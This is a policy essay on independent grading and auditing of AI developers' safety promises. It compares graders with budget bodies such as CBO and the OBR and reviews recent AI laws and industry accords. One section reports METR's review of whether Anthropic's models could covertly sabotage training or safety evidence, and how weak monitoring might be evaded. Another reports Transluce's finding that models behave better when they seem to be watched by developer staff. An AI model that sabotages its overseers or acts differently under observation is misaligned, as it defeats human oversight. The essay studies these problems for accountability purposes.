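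The institute has a partial defence, since outside experts award the grades. But it selects the indicators and collects the evidence. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, also leads Encode, which, like the institute, campaigns for AI regulation. People who know enough to grade AI safety usually have strong views about it. Including some critics of regulation on the panel would make it easier to see how much the grades depend on those views.

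SaferAI has a different conflict of interest, because its researchers scored a framework that SaferAI had helped G42 write. G42 may have deserved its third place, but advisers who know what a grader looks for can also help a company tailor its framework to the criteria without improving its safety practices, and readers can't tell from a good score which happened. SaferAI's published reasons help readers check for this, but a scorer should still have someone else grade its current and former clients.

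Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports, subject to the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than leaving the choice to executives alone, because the trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly. But it can't do much for a strict reviewer whom Anthropic never proposes. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a reviewer with access can still be critical. But a reviewer also needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and that access can matter to a research group as much as a fee. The trust could remove some of the pressure to please Anthropic by drawing up the list of reviewers itself and appointing them for several years.

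### An industry body, and who would audit the auditors

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks, first reported by CNN, to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, member-funded organisation that oversees American brokers.

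Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Three developers could copy FINRA's funding by agreeing among themselves, but they would need a law to copy the compulsory membership and government supervision. Without one, they would pay for the tests, influence the design and be free to leave after a bad result. They could also design tests that their own models pass and that smaller competitors can't afford.

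An industry body would have some advantages. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they could set up a testing organisation faster than most governments. Elon Musk has suggested letting rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. But rivals have reasons to exaggerate each other's faults, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon be testing them.

Even honest testers may achieve little on their own. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix what the tests find.

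Paid auditors raise the question of who checks their work. The White House's September accord with AI companies calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune, warns that a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to examine so little that customers mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate.

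Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The warning is still sound, because both problems could arise regardless of who pointed them out. But under the proposed remedies, the developer would still pay its auditor, which is how firms like Schellman make their money.

Finance offers one answer to "who audits the auditors?" After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on those companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members, and Congress oversees the commission. The people at the top of this chain don't earn fees from the companies whose accounts are in question, and voters can eventually replace some of them, though nobody in the chain is perfectly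 neutral.

### Who should pay?

Experimental evidence suggests that payment changes what auditors report. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many of those auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

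The trial changed several things at once, so we can't credit the improvement to payment alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier to repeat than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. But that difference should make an AI auditor's source of income matter more, because a generous judgment is harder to expose than a false measurement.

Each way of funding a scorer removes one kind of pressure and adds another:

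| Who pays | Pressure it removes | Pressure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being scored, through fees | Politicians and donors have no hold over the scorer | A harsh score can cost the scorer a customer |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | No single developer can stop paying after a bad grade | Developers can lobby together for a smaller levy or a weaker scorer |
| The public budget | Developers have no financial hold | Politicians can cut the money, or protect a company they see as a national asset |
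| Philanthropic donors | Neither developers nor politicians control the money | Donors may have strong views on AI or shares in a developer, and can lose interest |

CBO requested $76.3 million for fiscal year 2027, 85 percent of it for pay and benefits (Swagel, *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*). If lawmakers punished it with a 20 percent cut that fell evenly across its budget, it would lose about 54 of its 270 staff. A levy that raised the same amount from the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost each of them an average of about $8.5 million a year. Larger developers could pay more so that the levy didn't drive out small ones.

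A levy looks like the best main source of money for an official scorer, if a law fixes the rate for several years and lets the scorer spend the money without a yearly vote. Otherwise the levy would carry the same risk as a public budget. The law would also have to keep developers from choosing their own auditors. In Gujarat, the researchers changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen. A central fund would achieve much less if each company could still pick the most lenient firm on the list.

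Graders funded by donors would still be useful alongside an official scorer. They could publish when the official scorer had no director or its budget was under threat, and a large gap between their grade and the official one would give outsiders a reason to look for a mistake. Developers would no doubt quote the higher grade, much as each party quoted whichever of CBO's two scores suited it in 2025.

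## What must a scorer be allowed to see, and what should follow from its score?

Secure funding and a fixed term don't help a scorer much if the people it scores can withhold information and ignore its scores. Budget scorers have some protection against both. The law obliges government departments to give them information, and parliamentary rules can make it harder to pass a bill that scores badly. AI developers still mostly decide what outsiders may see, and until 2026 hardly any law penalised them for breaking a safety framework.

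### The right to ask

Under the 1974 budget law, any federal agency must give CBO's director, on request, whatever available material the director considers necessary, unless disclosing it would break another law. CBO must protect the material as strictly as the agency does, and CBO staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking it. This lets CBO use confidential records and still publish its estimates.

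Britain's OBR has a similar right to government information and can require officials to explain it. But before the March 2024 forecast, the Treasury didn't tell the OBR about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets for the coming year, and the OBR didn't know to ask. After reviewing the episode, the OBR said that with this information it would have made a materially different judgment about spending. The Treasury then accepted the OBR's recommendations for fuller disclosure.

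In 2012, Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, asked departments how they would carry out C$5.2 billion of spending cuts, and many refused to tell him. Page asked the Federal Court whether his mandate entitled him to the details, but in 2013 the court dismissed the case as hypothetical. Since 2017, the officer has been able to report a refusal to Parliament, which can then decide whether to put pressure on the government.

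A scorer of AI commitments would therefore need the right to question developers, and developers would also need a duty to disclose bad news without being asked. Someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes over access.

### What happens when a bill scores badly

In the US Senate, a budget score matters mainly because of points of order, which are formal objections that a bill breaks the rules. Suppose the budget resolution lets a committee add $10 billion to spending, and CBO estimates that its bill would add $12 billion. Any senator can object. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the bill can't go forward unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to waive the rule. So the sponsor has to find $2 billion in savings or win votes from the other party.

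A point of order has no effect unless a member raises it, and the House can avoid one more easily than the Senate. The House majority usually adopts a special rule for debating each major bill, which can waive points of order and needs only a simple majority to pass. A score that forces a rewrite in the Senate can therefore make no difference in the House. The automatic cuts under the pay-as-you-go law are weaker still, since Congress has cancelled or postponed them every time.

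In Britain, the lack of a score gave investors a reason to doubt the government's tax plan. On 23 September 2022, the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in his mini-budget. The OBR had offered to prepare a forecast, but Kwarteng didn't ask for one. Investors sold British government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England stepped in five days later to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and the government soon dropped most of the tax cuts. A forecast might not have prevented the sell-off, because investors also disliked the borrowing itself and many pension funds had made risky investments.

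The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 responded to this episode. The Treasury must now ask the OBR to assess tax or spending measures before the government announces them if they would cost at least 1 percent of national output in any year, which was about £28 billion at the time. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce its own assessment as soon as practicable. The mini-budget would have been well over this threshold. The requirement wouldn't cover a £25 billion tax cut, and it exempts temporary responses to emergencies.

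The government may still go ahead with a measure that the OBR thinks will be ruinous. The Act only makes sure that people can see the assessment, so ministers can't escape it by making the score look better. They can still avoid the assessment by keeping a measure just under 1 percent or calling it an emergency, and Parliament can repeal the Act by an ordinary vote.

### Fines for breaking a safety framework

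California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made safety frameworks enforceable when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework and follow it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same limit applies to false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

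SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, including thresholds, mitigations and the risks of using models inside the company, but lets the developer decide what to promise on each. A developer that writes "we may halt development" instead of "we will halt development" has made no promise it can break.

SB 53 gives the state limited access and doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state may learn more from those reports than from the summaries.

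*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. The aim is to gather evidence before writing stricter rules that might turn out to be wrong. One question the report raises about putting the law into effect is how detailed the frameworks should be. This matters because a vague framework leaves the state very little to enforce.

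New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a bill with fines ten times as high and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but its leaders and Hochul agreed to lower the fines and drop the ban.

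The European Union goes furthest on access. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and send the office a report on each model before release. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Meta declined to sign the Code but must still obey the Act.

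Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to withdraw the model. These powers are the closest that anyone has over AI developers to CBO's right to information, and unlike CBO's right, they are backed by fines.

| | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can see | Largest fine |
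|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Published framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Act in force, Code voluntary | Documents and the model itself, if the Commission asks | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
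| White House accord | Voluntary | Whatever the company shows its auditor | None |

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. In the earlier example of a pause that costs a company $2 billion, California's fine wouldn't change the decision even if the company were certain to pay it. The fine under SB 53 probably matters less than an official finding that a company broke its safety promises, which could bring lawsuits, worry investors and embarrass its staff.

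### What will the White House's auditors check?

The White House accord and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies made the deal with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and signed the Joint Commitment, a four-point document. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX had bought it.

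The companies promised controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). They also promised to obtain outside assessments, have an independent board committee review progress, and give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

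The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
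| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts in December can check whether a company has a monitoring team and a roadmap, but may not have a finished standard to compare its controls with. The Joint Commitment describes the assessments only in broad terms. In February, the auditor could check whether the controls meet the company's own standards, which might be low. Checking whether the controls would stop a dangerous model is much harder, and nothing due in December requires it.

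A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract. As Stan points out, the companies haven't agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, and the list has no date for publishing the results either. Under the scoring rule for deferred commitments, a company would earn credit for hiring an auditor but none yet for the audit.

Supporters see the agreement as a first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it largely positive but says it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race will reduce the risks. Both could be right, since the companies could use these audits to develop methods that a later law makes compulsory. But a company that dislikes its first audit can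 currently leave without penalty.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has written much more detailed rules for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is significantly redacted. The policy counts a report as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

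Anthropic's own people decide whether both conditions hold, but the policy limits their discretion. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees can read the full version, so they can object if the public version is misleading. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but that review may be private.

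In the public report, Anthropic can redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for other reasons it doesn't list. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain each one briefly. The outside reviewer sees nearly everything, because Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then says publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any of them affect a disagreement with Anthropic.

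These are good terms, but the review comes late. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the trust the next day, the reviewer must receive it by 9 March. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, which could mean 8 April. By then, the company may have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at the report, and may later require this. It has not promised to change its decision or to reply if the reviewer disagrees.

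A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. By design, it focuses on procedure and not on "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and that the right people signed it, even if its argument was poor. A pass would be like finding that a budget bill had a cost estimate, without judging whether the estimate was right.

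### What METR learned from the withheld evidence

Anthropic had not concluded that any model in its August 2026 risk report crossed the research threshold, so its policy didn't require an outside review, but it obtained outside reviews anyway. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. A model with wide access to the company's systems could, for example, interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence used to judge whether that successor is safe.

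Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to think the risk is low. Its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. They are also very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent many of the worst outcomes.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July, but mainly because the model was too weak to do much harm. The reviewers put less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A model's weakness offers protection only until a stronger model replaces it, whereas good monitoring might still work on the next model. A scorer who recorded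 only "low risk" would leave out the reviewers' reasons and doubts, which are the most useful part of the review.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made the monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested. Someone who graded Anthropic on the public version alone would probably have given it too much credit.

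Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redactions other than hiding its failures, since an example of something the monitors missed could teach people, or future models, how to evade the monitors. But even honest redactions will tend to make safeguards look better than they are, because the examples that are most dangerous to publish are often the ones that expose a weakness.

A scorer with private access could correct for this by publishing two marks, one based on the public evidence and one based on all the evidence. If a developer's monitoring earned 60 out of 100 on the first and 45 on the second, readers would learn that the withheld material was unfavourable without seeing it. If the second mark were higher, the developer would have a reason to redact less.

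METR's access in October was still narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so Anthropic's staff had chosen the evidence. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and none to its conclusions. But if a company vetoed a harsher review, the public might never hear of it.

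### How much access is enough?

METR got better terms for its next reviews, in November. For its study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw extensive internal data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures let readers tell which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

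Anthropic began giving METR wider access three weeks before those reviews came out. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since 15 October, six METR staff have had company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed this arrangement in September, he said the company could redact sensitive or proprietary information but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Experts quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were unimpressed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has already lost. He also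 says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. Yet he worries that auditors who work beside a company's staff will become their friends and find it harder to criticise them.

Access to the model can mislead too. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically with people who appeared to work for AI developers. The average effect was small, but an evaluator working inside the company might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone foresee new problems. A scorer would need both records of ordinary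 use and tests designed to look for problems.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic doubt about private audits. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false. If the evidence stays private, the public must rely on the auditor's judgment, and other researchers can't help develop better standards. CBO can work with confidential tax records because economists broadly agree on how to add up taxes. An AI scorer needs more public debate about its methods, so it should push for the evidence to be published even when it has seen all of it.

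### Does liability make developers promise less?

Developers can avoid breaking a promise by not making it. Under its policy, Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. It wrote its "frontier compliance framework" for this purpose. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, complains that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on using models internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports this criticism and says that Amodei defended both the separate framework and the end of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment as necessary for flexibility.

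A company may put its ambitious promises in a document that nobody can enforce and modest ones in a document that the state can enforce. A reader might then think that all of them are legally enforceable. A scorer should grade the two documents separately and show which promises carry a penalty if broken.

Liability may add to the pressure on developers to promise less, but that pressure clearly existed without it. xAI and Google DeepMind, for example, had both loosened the wording of their frameworks by September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but the reason it gave was its competitors' behaviour.

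Liability could be worthwhile even if it makes some companies withdraw their promises. Suppose ten developers promise to halt if their models become too dangerous, and each has a 20 percent chance of keeping the promise without a penalty. On average, two would halt when needed. If a large fine raised that chance to 80 percent but made half of the developers withdraw, an average of four would halt. The fine would do harm only if at least eight of the ten withdrew. These numbers are invented, and a $1 million fine would raise the chance much less. But counting withdrawn promises isn't enough to show that a penalty has failed.

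Stronger consequences also give people more reason to game the score. The Senate's limits on deficits led the drafters of the 2017 tax law to add expiry dates, and an AI law that blocked any model graded below a C would give developers a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to tailor their frameworks to the grader. The scorer would face pressure too, since a single examiner's judgment could decide whether a company earned any money from a model.

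Lawmakers could reduce these problems by attaching different consequences to different failures. The law could require minimum promises, such as a checkable threshold for each major risk, so that developers couldn't escape liability by promising nothing. It could reserve its largest fines for hiding evidence or lying to the scorer. A developer that admitted crossing a threshold would then face a smaller penalty than one that concealed it, which should make honesty more attractive.

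Lawmakers could borrow the British rule for the score. Before releasing a major new model, a developer would have to give the scorer its evidence, then wait until the score was public or 30 days had passed. It could still release a model that scored badly, but customers, insurers and regulators would know the score. The time limit would keep a slow scorer from blocking a release indefinitely. It would also give developers a reason to send evidence late or disorganized, so the 30 days should start only when the scorer has what it needs. A judge or regulator should settle any dispute about whether it does.

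Some releases will be urgent, such as an update that fixes a dangerous flaw, so the rule would need a waiver. Under its current policy, Anthropic's board can change the company's rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a little like letting only a bill's sponsors vote on whether to waive a point of order. A regulator should instead decide whether to grant the waiver and publish its reasons. The waiver should expire after a few weeks, and the score should still follow.

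## Do independent scores change what governments and companies do?

Euro-area governments made less optimistic budget forecasts where an independent body, such as a fiscal council, published its own, and some AI developers have published documents that graders asked for. But the scorers may not have caused either change. Governments that already want budget discipline may be more likely to create fiscal councils, and AI developers also have to satisfy lawmakers and investors. There is also fairly good evidence that limits on deficits push governments towards tricks that the limits don't cover.

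### Forecasts that stopped at the limit

Euro-area governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national output, and each year they send the EU forecasts of how they will do it. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared official forecasts with what happened in 17 European countries, mostly from 1999 to 2011. If a government forecast a deficit of 1 percent and ran one of 3 percent, the error was 2 points. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5 points one year ahead, 1.3 points two years ahead and 2.4 points three years ahead.

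The limit seems to have made the forecasts worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro-area governments only once forecast a deficit above 3 percent two years ahead. Yet their deficits exceeded that limit more often than those of the other countries in the study. Euro-area governments already over the limit were also 1.7 points more optimistic about the following year than governments outside the euro with deficits above 3 percent.

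Among euro-area countries over the limit, governments' forecasts were much less biased where an independent body published its own budget forecast. The average error was 2.7 points smaller one year ahead and 2.8 points smaller two years ahead. No EU country legally required its government to use the independent forecast, although Austria's government had to explain publicly why it departed from that forecast. If the independent forecasts caused the improvement, they did so mostly through publicity, which is also the main power of today's AI graders.

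Frankel and Schreger warn against reading too much into this, because a country that values honest forecasts may be both more likely to create an independent forecaster and less likely to cheat anyway. Their comparison covers 15 countries and allows for shocks that hit all of them in the same year, but not for lasting differences between countries. If more careful countries tend to create councils, the comparison could make councils look effective even if they aren't.

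### Before and after a fiscal council

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, tried to deal with this problem by comparing each of 27 EU countries with itself over time. Their method removes anything permanent about a country, such as a tradition of cautious budgeting, and anything that affected the whole EU in a given year. These are the estimates from their basic model:

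| What they measured | Estimated change with a council | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | 0.34 points lower | 0.29 |
| Optimism of budget forecasts, before interest costs | 0.74 points lower | 0.53 |
| Size of errors in those budget forecasts, in either direction | 1.13 points lower | 0.60 |
| Margin by which governments met their fiscal rules | 1.06 points better | 0.55 |

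Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. None of these four estimates quite reaches that threshold, though the last two come close and reach it in some other versions of the model. All four suggest an improvement, and one of a full percent of national output would be large. But Beetsma and colleagues' conclusion that councils seem to "eliminate optimistic biases" in budget forecasts is stronger than these estimates support.

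They also suggest that councils improve compliance partly by improving budget forecasts. If so, a council's estimated effect should shrink once the model accounts for forecast errors. The estimate is no smaller, at about 1.3 points, so councils may work in some other way, or there may be too little data to tell.

Comparing a country's forecasts before and after it founds a council doesn't show whether the council caused any improvement either, because other things can change at the same time. Frankel and Schreger found the most over-optimistic forecasts in Greece, Ireland and Portugal. All three founded councils between 2010 and 2012, after the financial crisis had shown how wrong their earlier forecasts were. Their forecasts would probably have improved somewhat even without a council.

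EU law offers a possible way around this. Many countries created councils because the EU required them to, so the existence of those councils is weaker evidence that the government itself wanted discipline. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare them with councils that governments chose to create, but had too few cases to find a reliable difference. They also couldn't determine whether legal independence or a protected budget made a council more effective. The safeguards the OECD recommends are sensible, but this study doesn't show which of them matter.

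Measuring success by whether a government meets its fiscal rules has a further problem. Beetsma and colleagues warn that pressure to comply could encourage more sophisticated creative accounting, which their data wouldn't pick up.

### Where the deficits went

Milesi-Ferretti (2000), in *Good, Bad or Ugly?*, models creative accounting under a rule that applies to the deficit a government reports, which can differ from the true one. The government can cut the true deficit or disguise it, and its chance of being caught depends on how large the trick is and how open the budget is. The model explains why a government might cheat, but it doesn't estimate how often governments do.

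In *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, Koen and van den Noord (2004) listed publicly known measures that improved an EU country's budget figures by at least 0.1 percent of national output without a matching improvement in its finances. The first wave came in the 1990s, when countries had to bring their deficits down to 3 percent to join the euro. In 1997, for example, Italy levied a "Eurotax" that it planned to pay back later. Several governments took over the pension obligations of companies they were privatising in exchange for lump sums, which they counted as revenue.

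The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, approved that treatment of pension payments in 1996 and 2003, even though many members of its advisory committee objected. One participant later recalled that "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it". A scorer can therefore legitimize an accounting trick by approving it.

A second wave of one-off income came from selling mobile-phone licences, and a third came in the early 2000s as a downturn pushed deficits back towards the limit. In a statistical test covering 1993 to 2003, Koen and van den Noord found that gimmicks became more likely when the deficit rules were closer to constraining governments. Limits on debt had a weaker effect, according to the published abstract of *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*.

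The timing fits the idea that the rules caused the gimmicks, but recessions make this hard to prove. A recession pushes the deficit towards the limit, but it also leaves the government short of money, so it might sell buildings or offer a tax amnesty even without the rules. The list leaves out small measures and anything governments kept secret, so it understates the total.

Alt, Lassen and Wehner later used the same data to study how accounting tricks in the EU depended on fiscal rules and on how open a country's budget process was. According to a summary in Public Finance Focus' *Below the line*, governments in less transparent countries used these tricks before elections and in downturns, and the effect of elections reached about 1 percent of national output. The pattern held even without Greece, the most notorious case. More open countries sometimes broke the deficit limit, but they generally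 reported doing so.

Other economists have found similar behaviour outside the euro. William Easterly argued in 1999 that a government under pressure to reduce its debt may sell assets or take on hidden obligations, and end up no better off. He drew much of his evidence from developing countries. In 2012 Timothy Irwin, then at the IMF, sorted such devices into hidden borrowing, asset sales, deferred spending and forgone investment. All of them make today's deficit look smaller but increase later ones. These studies describe the behaviour well, but it's hard to tell how much of it was caused by outside pressure, because governments under such pressure are often in a crisis already.

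If a government's debt rises by more than its deficit, the difference is called a stock-flow adjustment, and some economists treat it as a sign of hidden borrowing. A well-known paper by Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff, *What Do Deficits Tell us About Debts?*, found that the EU's fiscal rules had led governments to hide deficits in these adjustments. Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) reply in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union* that much of the evidence in this field comes from calculating the adjustment incorrectly.

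Suppose a government borrows €50 billion, €30 billion for services and €20 billion for interest. Its deficit and the rise in its debt are both €50 billion, and it has hidden nothing. A researcher who subtracts only the €30 billion from the rise in debt will find €20 billion that seems unexplained. When Alves and colleagues rebuilt the figures for 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024, the correlation between the adjustment (the change in debt that the deficit doesn't explain) and the budget balance fell from −0.77 to −0.13.

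That seriously weakens studies that built the measure this way, but it doesn't show that governments avoided creative accounting. When a government takes a lump sum in exchange for paying future pensions, its deficit and debt fall by the same amount, so a correct stock-flow adjustment is zero. Koen and van den Noord caught such cases because they looked at individual transactions. Anyone testing whether AI grades cause gimmicks would need to do the same.

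### What AI companies did about outside findings

The most systematic evidence on AI comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard. They collected findings about advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then searched for public signs that companies or governments had acted on these findings.

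| | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |

The researchers found no adequate public response to 86 percent of the significant-risk findings. They counted a response only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Governments did little better. The study found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

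The true response rate is probably higher than 14 percent, because a company that fixes a flaw quietly, or announces the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 unanswered problems, they would have dealt with 57 percent of the total, but nobody outside the companies can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from many institutions, says outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The Congressional Budget Office's influence is similarly hard to measure, because sponsors often rewrite a bill after seeing a private estimate.

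The study also has no comparison group, so we don't know how often companies fix equally serious problems that their own staff find, or what they would have done if the evaluators had reported privately. The results give good reason to doubt that publishing a finding is enough to get a visible response, but they don't show how much publishing helps.

### A year of grades

The AI Safety Index tracks the companies themselves, though for a short time. Seven companies appear in all three of the latest editions:

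| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose by 0.24 points and then lost most of that gain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ended the year with clearly higher scores than they started with. The four lowest companies as a group did not improve after a year of very low grades, averaging 0.82 in the first of these editions and 0.83 in the last.

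I would not put much weight on either the rise or the fall.

 

DeepSeek's score almost tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, which seems to reflect changes in the grading more than changes in the company.

Individual changes are easier to trace than changes in averages. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the Future of Life Institute suggested it in summer 2025, when only OpenAI had published one. The institute's grade may have contributed, but so may California's new protections for AI whistleblowers, which had taken effect in January 2026.

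The same doubt applies to the safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports in its summer 2026 edition that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks, and it links the timing to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its coverage of manipulation, misalignment and its internal use of models. These changes improve the text, but a company facing a legal deadline would have had to write much of it anyway.

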